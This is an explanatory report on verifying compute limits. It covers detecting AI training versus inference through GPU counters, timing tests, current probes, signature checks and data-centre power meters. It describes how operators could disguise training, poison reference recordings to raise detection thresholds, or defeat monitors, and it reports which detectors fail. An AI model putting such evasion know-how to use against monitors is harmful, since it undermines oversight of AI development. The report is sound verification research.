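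An outside meter can at least check the chip's reported power. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's during 49 workloads. For undisguised work, each extra watt the GPU reported came with an extra 0.97 watts at the wall, so the counter was accurate. Some disguises also made the computer's main processor work hard, which raised the power used outside the GPU from 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. The GPU's counters could not show this increase. But this comparison is much simpler on a single desktop than in a data centre, where one meter may cover thousands of chips.

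Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on three safeguards when the operator owns the hardware. The first is a tamper-resistant way to read the counters off the chip. The second is a signed channel to the verifier. The chip signs each message with a secret key held in its hardware and includes a random number that the verifier has just sent, so an old recording would contain the wrong number. The third is attestation, or cryptographic evidence that the agreed monitoring software is running. Without it, the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

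The verifier needs all three, because a valid signature on a false reading shows only which chip sent it, and true readings are useless if someone has replaced the classifier.

### Hardware that could supply the safeguards

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal for supplying them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read some of the AI chip's internal state, so it would have its own read path. It would sign its reports with a private key and run open-source firmware that every party could examine. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the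 key, so it could no longer sign anything. It could also be set to destroy the AI chip.

A working flexHEG would make much of the telemetry classifier unnecessary. A processor that can observe the instructions could estimate the amount of training directly, and Petrie and colleagues envision signed statements that a model took less than a certain number of operations. But such a device would no longer be content-agnostic in Rahman and Tajdari's sense, because it would have access to confidential material, and secrecy would depend on its firmware releasing only the agreed conclusions. A simpler device that only read and signed the nine counters would stay closer to content-agnostic and would probably be easier to build.

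Neither device is ready for use in late 2026. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that supporters of flexHEGs demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, and also reports about $4 million in funding. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari rates both flexHEGs and on-chip counting of operations as needing research and development. Adapting the counters that chips already have is the cheapest option, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile operator because Nvidia designed those counters for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if the companies had begun in April 2026, enough of the chips would not be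 in use until some time between late 2031 and spring 2034.

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that collects power, temperature and utilisation readings from data-centre GPUs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the GPU also signs evidence about its firmware and configuration, which Nvidia checks against the expected values. The signing keys and remote checks that a verifier would need therefore exist in some form. But the signature does not cover the power readings, which still come from a program on the customer's server. In December 2025, Nvidia described the service as optional and said that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

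The company has little reason to go further unless customers or governments demand it. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, still pending in November 2026, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia staff privately told one of its sponsors that Nvidia could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if the bill passes, knowing a chip's location won't show whether its power readings are true.

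### Testing a GPU without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues try to avoid relying on the counters. They assume that the operator may have tampered with both the server and the GPU, so they give the GPU a task and time the answer. Every task includes fresh random numbers, so the operator cannot prepare answers in advance. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

Three of the researchers' four tests are puzzles that load different parts of the chip: a search for a number that meets a condition, a chain of calculations that has to run in order, and the multiplication of large matrices, the main operation in AI models. When the researchers ran these puzzles alongside language models doing inference, larger models generally caused longer delays. The puzzles run continuously, use extra power and slow down legitimate work.

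The fourth test checks memory. The verifier fills most of the GPU's memory with random data (60 gigabytes in the experiments on an H100) and at unpredictable moments asks for a calculation that needs the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU must fetch it over a slower link. In the experiments, this added more than 350 milliseconds, and the delay was clear when the researchers ran a 72-billion-weight version of Qwen alongside the test. The test uses hardly any extra power because the GPU does little between requests, but it takes up memory that an honest operator may need for its own models.

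These tests can suggest that a GPU is busy or that its memory is full, but they do not show what the GPU is running. They would therefore suit a rule that certain chips must stay idle better than a rule that they may run only inference. Monfared and colleagues tried the tests alongside inference, not training, and did not measure detection or false-alarm rates. Their method also allows another GPU of the same model to run the test in its place, so an operator with spare chips could keep one free for the tests. To prevent this, the verifier would have to test all the chips at once.

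## A current probe on the chip's power cable

A verifier that owns the sensor doesn't have to trust the chip's counters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested such a sensor on one Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They clamped a coil around the GPU's power cable and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. A classifier using a single recording distinguished training, inference and non-AI work about 97% of the time, even for AI models not in its training data.

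### How the coil works

The sensor is a Rogowski coil, a thin, flexible winding of wire that loops around a cable. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, and this produces a voltage in the coil:

*V* = −(*μ*₀*NA* / *l*) × d*I*/d*t*

Here *I* is the current in the cable, *N* is the number of turns in the coil, *A* is the area of one turn, *l* is the length of the winding and *μ*₀ is a physical constant. The voltage depends on how fast the current changes, so a circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the current.

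The coil has no electrical contact with the cable and no data connection to the server. The operator's software can forge a counter reading, but it can change the coil's reading only by changing the chip's work and therefore the current, usually at some disadvantage to the operator.

A steady current produces no voltage in the coil, and GPUs run on direct current, so the probe cannot measure average power. It detects only fluctuations faster than about 34 per second, which can be evidence of what kind of work the chip is doing but not how much. Slower patterns can be detected indirectly, because the strength of the fluctuations changes as the chip moves from one task to another. Gargiulo and Kulp tracked that strength in steps of two milliseconds.

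An operator with access to the probe or its data line might still interfere with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that a real deployment would need its own rules and tamper-resistant equipment to get accurate readings to the verifier. The probe also misses some of the current. Kimpson (2026), who used the same model of probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, points out that a GPU also draws power through its slot in the server, which the coil does not cover.

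### The recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp ran 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several batches before each optimiser update. This gave 680 recordings, and they made another 250 of 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, generating random numbers, copying data and leaving the GPU idle.

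To keep the classifier from relying on accidental clues, the researchers loaded the model afresh for every run, so that earlier work on the GPU could not affect the recording. They also used the same batch size and text length for a model's inference as for its ordinary fine-tuning, so the two kinds of recording differed only in what the chip was doing.

### Why the optimiser update stands out

The forward and backward passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The optimiser update does only a few operations per weight but moves a lot of data. Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. Together these typically take up 8 bytes per weight, according to *Gefen* (2026), a paper on a new optimiser.

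For a model with 4 billion weights, the averages come to 32 gigabytes. The chip has to read them all and write back the new values, moving 64 gigabytes in total. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the H200's memory speed as 4.8 terabytes a second, so the transfer takes at least 13 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about one. Real updates can take longer because standard software goes through the same data several times, as *NOVAK* (2026) explains.

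The signal from the power cable becomes quieter while the arithmetic circuits wait for data. A recording of training therefore contains a brief dip for each update, which recordings of inference lack.

The update also has a larger share of the signal's power above 20 kHz (20,000 cycles a second), about 1.5% compared with 0.4% during inference. Almost all the power is below 20 kHz in every phase, and the differences between phases are clearest below 200 Hz. The forward pass of training looks much like inference, as expected, since the chip is doing nearly the same calculation.

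### Accuracy, and how fast the probe must sample

Like Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp used a two-stage random forest. Theirs relies on 30 features of each recording, 22 of which describe the mix of frequencies. The other eight describe how the signal's strength changes over time, such as how regularly a pattern repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. None of them depends on the signal's absolute size.

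To test the classifier on unfamiliar models, the researchers divided the models into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, until every group had served as the test. Accuracy averaged 96.6%. But 510 of the 930 recordings are training, so a program that always answered "training" would be right 55% of the time. The researchers therefore also report macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of recordings given that label that deserve it) with recall (the share of that class that the classifier finds):

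F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The classifier scored 0.955, while a program that always answered "training" would score 0.24.

The probe took almost 10 million readings a second, far more than the classifier needed. Gargiulo and Kulp thinned out the recordings and repeated the test at lower rates:

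| Readings per second | Reduction | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.77 million | none | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1.22 million | 8-fold | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 305,000 | 32-fold | 96.1% | 0.948 |
| 153,000 | 64-fold | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 128-fold | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 256-fold | 94.6% | 0.928 |

At 38,000 readings a second, a recording captures frequencies up to 19 kHz, which just covers the range that contains almost all the signal. Accuracy was lower at 76,000 readings a second than at 38,000, which makes no physical sense, so differences of two or three points in this table probably mean little.

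The lower rate would make monitoring much more practical. At two bytes per reading, the full rate produces about 1.7 terabytes of data per chip per day, and the lowest rate less than 7 gigabytes. A slower recording also gives an analyst less information about the model. However, the reported results cover only undisguised work, and a slower probe might be worse at catching an operator who is trying to hide something.

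### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. Three of the disguises hid full fine-tuning, and the fourth hid LoRA, whose smaller update leaves a shorter dip. They tested three versions of the classifier, one trained on no disguises, one trained on every disguise except the one under test, and one trained on every disguise but not on the model under test.

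| Training to detect | No disguises seen | Other disguises seen | All disguises seen, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, three disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Disguised LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Disguised LoRA, with a second test | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The ranges show how much the results vary among the 17 models. The classifier did much worse with an unfamiliar disguise than with an unfamiliar model. This is a problem for a verifier, who can record new models as they come out but can't record a disguise it doesn't know about.

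The second test was what made disguised LoRA detectable. The forest's features describe the whole five seconds, and in these recordings the update takes up only about 1% of that time, too little to shift them much. The second test looks for the dip itself. It finds the 20 milliseconds in which the signal is weakest and computes

depth = 1 − (average strength in those 20 milliseconds / median strength in the recording).

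A recording with no dip has a depth near zero. Disguised LoRA typically reached a depth of 0.68, meaning the signal fell by about two-thirds. An idle moment can also cause a dip, so the test also checks the signal's frequencies. During an update, most of the signal lies below 10 kHz, while an idle GPU produces mainly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz. A probe that took 38,000 readings a second could not pick up that tone, so the frequency check might need a faster probe than the forest does.

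Gargiulo and Kulp set the depth threshold so that the second test caused no new false alarms on the undisguised recordings. When they set the threshold using some recordings and tried it on others, the second test did add false alarms. A day has 17,280 five-second periods, so even one false alarm per thousand periods would mean about 17 a day for each chip.

The probe did better at detecting disguised LoRA than the chip's own counters. Using those counters, Rahman and Tajdari detected their hardest version 43% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the improvement to the probe's much faster readings. That is plausible, since a counter read once a second would hardly register a dip lasting a few hundredths of a second. But Rahman and Tajdari's test was also harder, because they designed their disguise with knowledge of the classifier, while Gargiulo and Kulp say their disguises were not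 meant as a comprehensive test.

Disguise also cut training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models tested, compared with normal full fine-tuning, so a job would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Disguising LoRA caused a 69% loss of speed on the smallest model and 34% on the largest, so these figures are a poor guide to the slowdown on a frontier model.

### From one chip to a data centre

All of these results come from one GPU in one machine. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the method to carry over to other chips because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did, but nobody has shown this for the current probe. The dips could also look different in a large training run. Developers often divide the weights among many chips, so each chip has fewer to update and its dip may be shorter. Chips also wait for one another while they exchange gradients, which could cause other kinds of dips.

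A more serious limitation is that the inference recordings contain only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation that follows. Prompt processing is a demanding test in one respect, because it is nearly identical to the forward pass of training. But a chatbot spends much of its time generating text, and memory speed limits generation, as it does the optimiser update. The experiment therefore can't show how often an ordinary chatbot server would set off a false alarm.

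Long gaps between updates could also be a problem. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, and for three models the researchers shortened the gradient accumulation to ensure this. If a developer went longer than five seconds between updates, some recordings would contain no update.

The verifier would also need physical access to every chip it monitored, and Gargiulo and Kulp think it would probably need a permanent presence on site. A site with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 probes, along with equipment to record and protect their readings. The H200 they tested is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Many GPUs in large training clusters are modules mounted directly on a circuit board, with no separate cable to put a coil around, so a verifier would have to measure the current somewhere else.

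Researchers can work on some of these problems without buying a data-centre GPU. The company Amodo Design hosted the H200 for this experiment as part of its Side Channel Cloud, a shared facility that gives security researchers access to GPUs with sensors already attached. MATS's *ISL* describes a project, led by Kulp at the MATS research training programme, in which fellows can use the facility and add new equipment. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes a set-up with an oscilloscope on the power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers can read these sensors from the same program that runs the AI model, which makes it easy to match a change in the signal to a step in the computation. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all their recordings, so other groups can test new classifiers on them.

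Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on another set of recordings from an H200 at Amodo. The classifier trained without examples of disguises wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing as training, but it missed every part of a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. The classifier trained with disguises caught that run and two similar ones, but it also wrongly flagged all of the prompt processing.

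The test was hard because Kimpson used a model with only 168 million weights, far smaller than any in the original experiment, took about 200,000 readings a second, and processed the signal differently. But a verifier would face differences like these at every new site, and there was no warning of which way either classifier would fail.

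## Checking a chip against recordings of its declared work

A verifier can record only the work the operator is allowed to do and flag anything that looks different, instead of teaching a classifier to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart proposed this in a November 2024 report. Kimpson calls the method the signature check and published a test of it in November 2026, using sensors outside the chip. Kimpson found no earlier test of this kind.

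### Record first, monitor later

In Scher and Thiergart's version, an inspector reads the operator's code while the chips run an approved job, such as inference on the operator's most popular model. Because the inspector knows what the chips are doing, the power draw or network traffic measured during this run can serve as the job's signature. Afterwards the inspector sees only the measurements and compares them with the signature. If they stop matching, the inspector asks to see the code again and finds either a violation or a new job that needs its own signature.

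Scher and Thiergart expect comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work to work better than using a classifier the verifier has trained at home, partly because the operator may use software, model designs or even chips that the verifier has never seen. The comparison is also harder to fool. Suppose training keeps chips at 40% of their peak speed and inference keeps them at 20%. An operator could match the lower figure by training at half speed, and a government might accept the delay. To pass the comparison, the same training run would have to resemble one particular job in detail, such as a compressed 70-billion-weight Llama model running on 128 H100s.

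*ShadowScope* (2025), a computer security paper, takes a similar approach, checking GPU programs against a "golden" recording of their side-channel signals. It checks each segment of the recording separately so that small differences in timing don't spoil the match. The program itself emits markers to show where the segments begin and end. A treaty verifier couldn't rely on these markers, because the operator controls the program.

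In a variant that Baker and colleagues described in July 2025, the verifier records the declared jobs on its own chips, which are similar to the operator's and sit in a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed. It then counts how many of the operator's chip-hours show the expected patterns. This prevents the operator from hiding training in the recordings, but it only works if signatures recorded on the verifier's chips also match the same jobs on the operator's. A hidden backdoor could also make the verifier's chips behave differently from the operator's. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator might be able to calculate the expected signature instead. They also warn that an operator might complete a declared job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and use the time saved for something else.

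### Learning only from permitted work

Kimpson's recordings, the same ones used to test Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers, cover 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was generating text, processing prompts and idling. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training and five kinds of disguised training, including training alternated with inference and training run alongside it.

The detector examined five seconds of current at a time and computed 25 features of each window, adapted from the ones Gargiulo and Kulp used. It then used an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual items without examples of what "unusual" looks like. Each tree in the forest picks a feature at random, divides the windows at a random value of that feature, and keeps dividing the resulting groups in the same way. A window that resembles many others takes many divisions to separate from them, while an odd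 one soon ends up alone. scikit-learn, the free software library that Kimpson used, averages the result over all the trees, of which there were 500 here. The score is

*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*),

where *h* is the average number of divisions needed to isolate the window and *c* is the number one would expect for a data set of that size. A score of 0.5 or less is ordinary, and a score close to 1 is very unusual.

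Kimpson fitted the forest only to 57 minutes of declared work. Kimpson used a separate recording, with 14 minutes of text generation and 14 minutes of idling, to decide how unusual a window had to be for the detector to flag it. The threshold was 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in that recording exceeded. The detector therefore flagged a window if the forest could isolate it in fewer than about two-thirds of the expected number of divisions.

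The monitor examined a new window every second. It started an alarm only when three of the last five windows were flagged, and ended it after five unflagged windows in a row. If the windows were independent and the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of them, three or more out of five would be wrongly flagged about two times in a million. But each window shares four of its five seconds with the next, so one odd moment can affect several windows, and false alarms are more likely than that.

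### What the monitor caught

The detector flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. These figures cover only windows that contain at least one complete training step.

For a more realistic test, Kimpson ran the monitor over a whole day of recordings with 192 bursts of training hidden among declared inference. The bursts lasted between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. The recording cut four short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 cases in which an alarm was already on when the burst began. The result held when Kimpson varied the share of reference windows above the threshold from 1% to 10%, and when the alarm rule ranged from two windows in three to five in five. All the bursts alternated training with inference,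 so the test doesn't show how quickly the monitor would react to other disguises.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 28 minutes, which caused no alarms, and the test included no prompt processing. Kimpson calculates that, after such a short test, the true false alarm rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. That would be about 150 a day for a single busy chip.

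The gap between permitted and forbidden work was also narrow. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and training windows from 0.66 to 0.71. In the hidden run that most resembled declared work, the lowest score was 0.658, not far above the threshold of 0.629. Kimpson estimated that the threshold could be as high as 0.641 with different recordings.

Idle recordings caused much of this uncertainty. The detector flagged 9% of idle windows in the recording that set the threshold, but only 0.1% on the test day, one day earlier. Part of the cause may be that the equipment did not filter out fluctuations too fast for its sampling rate, which then appear in the data as false slow ones. These false fluctuations add almost nothing during training, but an idle GPU draws so little current that they could be up to 13 times as large as the real signal. Adding a filter might therefore change the threshold.

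Kimpson also trained an ordinary classifier on recordings from the same GPU, including examples of training. It detected the same 188 bursts as the signature check, but only 76% of the windows in one run with irregular timing. During the 28 minutes of text generation, the classifier raised three alarms and the signature check raised none, which is too little data to rank the two methods. The signature check has a clearer advantage in that the verifier can build it without collecting examples of training, disguised or otherwise.

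The experiment used one GPU and one language model with 168 million weights, while a frontier model can have thousands of times as many, spread over many chips. None of the disguises was adjusted in response to the detector, and none used the diluted form of LoRA that was hardest for earlier classifiers to catch. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a state that can run any code it likes to imitate permitted work. Because the gap between the scores was so narrow, that state might not have to change its training very much to avoid detection.

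### An alarm means "undeclared"

The signature check can't tell training from other undeclared work. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs that were not in the reference, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8% of the time, while the ordinary classifier raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that computed weight updates and then discarded them, so an alarm doesn't show that a model learned anything.

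This would be a serious defect under a rule that forbids only training, because an honest operator could set off alarms with a climate simulation. Kimpson's solution is an agreement that requires the operator to declare every workload. Any undeclared workload then breaks the agreement's procedures, whether or not it is training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

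### How a bad reference fails

An operator can corrupt the reference recordings deliberately, or a careless inspector can do so by accident. Kimpson tested both possibilities by changing the recordings the detector relies on.

If the operator declares text generation, prompt processing and idling, but the inspectors record only text generation, the detector treats everything else as undeclared work. In Kimpson's test, it flagged every window of prompt processing and 99.97% of idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the constant alarms show the verifier at once that something is wrong.

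In a variation on the same mistake, Kimpson kept the forest trained only on text generation but set the threshold using both text generation and idling. The forest gave idle windows very high scores because its training data included no idle GPUs. The threshold rule treated those scores as normal, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 bursts of training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so there was no visible sign of the problem.

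Training in the reference can have the same effect. The threshold is the score that 5% of the reference windows exceed, so if slightly more than 5% of them contain training, the threshold falls among the scores for training. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, and detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. The detector also flagged less of the declared work, so it would have seemed to be working better.

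The forest itself was harder to corrupt, but how much harder depended on the kind of training. When ordinary training made up 7% of its examples, the detector missed a new run of full fine-tuning entirely but still caught LoRA fine-tuning. The best-hidden run went completely undetected only when training reached 60% of the examples. Kimpson took these examples from existing recordings, and an operator who chose them deliberately might need fewer.

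A verifier therefore has to witness the recording under conditions in which the operator can't train. Kimpson points out that inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem. They can compare a warhead with a template measured from another one, but first they must establish that the template came from a real warhead. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code that is running.

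The inspectors also need to visit more than once. In a rough test, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of text generation on a single day. On average, these references flagged 29% of text generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the run they came from. The main reference, which used recordings from several days, flagged only 5 of 850 windows of text generation, although some of those windows had helped to build it. This could be a problem for Baker and colleagues' variant, because a recording from a different GPU might match even less well than a GPU's own recording from a day or two earlier.

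### Testing the monitor with known training

A monitor that flags nothing may be working properly, or it may be unable to detect training. The verifier can check by running a known training workload and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor whose threshold was set partly using data from idle periods, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, while the working version flagged all of them.

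But the same test would have missed the damage from the 90 seconds of training. At that threshold, the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run completely. Ordinary training looks so different from declared work that a moderately higher threshold barely changes how much of it the detector flags. The test therefore has to use training that resembles the declared work as closely as an operator's hidden training might.

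The verifier can build the detector without examples of disguised training but needs them to test it. If the detector passes, that is little evidence that it would catch subtler disguises than the ones the verifier tried. The tests must also run on the monitored chips, so the operator has to cooperate and may know when they are happening.

### What the operator has to reveal

Once the reference exists, inspectors can monitor a chip without access to the content of its work, as with any other use of a current probe, but they need such access to make the reference. Under Scher and Thiergart's proposal, inspectors see enough of the code to be sure what the chips are running, and that code can reveal how a model works. They suggest that inspectors might live on site, with limited contact with their home country, until the secrets they have seen go out of date, which could take months or a couple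 of years in a fast-moving field.

The operator can protect its data more easily than its code. A model should use the chips in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors can make the recording with harmless data and never see the sensitive data. In Baker and colleagues' variant, inspectors don't need to visit the operator's machines to make the recording, but the operator may have to run its workload on a cluster that both sides trust.

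Even without the code, a complete declaration reveals to the verifier what kinds of work the operator does. The declaration must also be updated constantly, because every new type of work with its own signature requires another recording and another inspection of the code. Kimpson's reference covered three activities of one small model, and a single detector could accept all three. A company that serves many models to varying numbers of users would have far more to declare, and nobody has measured how the effort of recording grows. Scher and Thiergart do not settle how finely to divide the work. If inference on the same model has the same signature with 16 chips as with 128, one recording covers both.

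False alarms also reduce privacy, because the operator may have to show inspectors private code or data to resolve them. A detector that often raises false alarms would gradually undo the secrecy that made the sensor attractive.

The declarations can also make other measurements more useful. Kimpson and colleagues found that a power reading puts a much tighter limit on hidden computation when the verifier can re-run the declared work. The detector they designed for a whole data centre's power supply also uses declared work to set its threshold.

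## A power meter for the whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip becomes impractical at large sites. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs, whose power all passes through 60 main switchboards. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson and colleagues investigate whether a verifier could detect training from a meter on a cable that feeds a row of racks or a whole building. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, their detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings. They have not yet tried it on a real data centre.

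### Why the power rises and falls

Power draw rises and falls rhythmically during training because the GPUs pause to exchange gradients. None of them can start the next step until the exchange is complete, and during it a GPU may draw little more power than an idle chip. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while communicating.

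The swings are this large because the chips pause together. If 10,000 GPUs each drop by 300 watts at the same moment, the site's power falls by 3 megawatts. If they rose and fell independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by about √10,000 × 300 watts, or 30 kilowatts. Measurements on small clusters are consistent with this. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the power of eight servers dropping together at regular intervals as they train a 70-billion-weight Llama model. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that the variation in power during fine-tuning grows in proportion to the number of servers.

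A single chip hardly shows the rhythm, because it has no other chips to wait for. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the chip's power draw varied by only a few watts out of 370 with each step.

Inference has no such rhythm, because requests start and finish continually and separate servers don't need to synchronize their work. The site's power still fluctuates, but the fluctuations spread over a wide range of frequencies.

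Training steps also vary in length. Every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A run that normally completes one step a second might slow to 0.8 steps a second for ten minutes and then recover. A test that looks for one fixed frequency could miss the run.

### Following a moving rhythm

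Kimpson and colleagues use a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where a faint signal can also change frequency. The detector identifies which frequencies are strong at each moment, then searches for a path through them that follows one slowly changing rhythm.

The detector takes five minutes of power readings, recorded 20 times a second, and cuts them into 36 overlapping 16-second frames, each starting eight seconds after the previous one. For each frame, it computes a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the spectrum has 23 frequencies in the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.

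The detector then divides the strength at each frequency by the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A result of 0 means the strength equals the median, and a result of 3 means it is about 20 times the median. Without this step, the detector could mistake a frame's larger power fluctuations across all frequencies for a rhythm.

Finally, the detector chooses one frequency in each frame to form a path. It adds up the strengths along the path and subtracts a penalty for every change of frequency. The recording's score is that of the best path:

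*V* = max (1/*N*) × [Σ *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) − *λ* Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

Here *N* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame *j*, and *L* is the logarithm from the previous step. The penalty *λ* is 1 for each move of 1/16 Hz.

Suppose there are only three frames and three frequencies, with these values of *L*:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
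| 1.0000 Hz | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The rhythm is speeding up. A path that follows it changes frequency twice and scores (3.0 + 2.8 + 2.9 − 2) / 3 = 2.23. The best path that stays at one frequency scores only (3.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 3 = 1.27. This example has 27 possible paths, while a real recording has 23^36. The detector can find the best path without trying them all by working through the frames in order and keeping only the best path to each frequency.

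During inference, the high values are scattered, and the penalty for jumping between them usually exceeds the gain. In one simulated recording of inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that two of their 200 simulated recordings of permitted work (1%) would exceed it and cause false alarms. Because the sample is small, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 3.6%.

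### Results against an operator who isn't hiding

The simulated training follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies whether AI data centres could destabilise the electricity grid. In the model, training steps repeat 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power falls by about 30% during each exchange of gradients. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own inference model and deliberately made its power fluctuate strongly.

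In each simulated site, one large job accounts for 90% of the peak computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has to determine whether the large job is training or inference.

The tracker detected every training run when the rhythm was steady or when it typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. Even with a drift of 1.5 Hz, it detected 96%. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz. For a run with one step a second, 0.1 Hz is a 10% change, which ordinary hardware trouble could cause.

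### The meter it needs

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as damaging and reduced detection to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. A one-second average covers one whole cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm, so the highs and lows cancel out. In general, averaging over *τ* seconds reduces a swing at frequency *f* to

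|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

of its true size. At 1 Hz, a half-second average preserves 64% of the swing and a one-second average preserves none.

At two readings a second, a rhythm faster than 1 Hz shows up as a false, slower one. This did no harm in the simulations, because the tracker found the false rhythm instead. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

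The filter would be useful on a real site, where unrelated fluctuations can produce false rhythms too. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Texas in October 2024, when grid instruments reporting 30 times a second showed a cryptocurrency mine's power swinging by 25 megawatts at 7.5 Hz. A faster recorder at the same place showed that the swings were actually 50 megawatts at about 23 Hz.

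Many existing power monitors are too slow. Meta's system reads its most important electrical equipment at most once every three seconds, and utilities' ordinary control systems typically update every one to five seconds. But utilities also use phasor measurement units, which report 30 to 120 times a second and are reliable between 0.1 and 2 Hz. A verifier would need its own protected instrument, but the instrument could use standard technology.

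### When the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows. The strongest concealment they found, a variant they tested separately, hid 73% of windows.

That form of concealment should not slow the chips down, but it makes the model learn less from the same compute. In an experiment with a 30-million-weight language model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings. A related form hid 55% of windows and required 267% more compute. These figures may differ for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger.

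A longer run gives the verifier more windows to examine, but its rhythm tends to stay much the same all day, and some rhythms are easier to hide than others. In the hardest cases, the tracker detected only 1% to 2% of a run's windows, barely above its 1% false-alarm rate.

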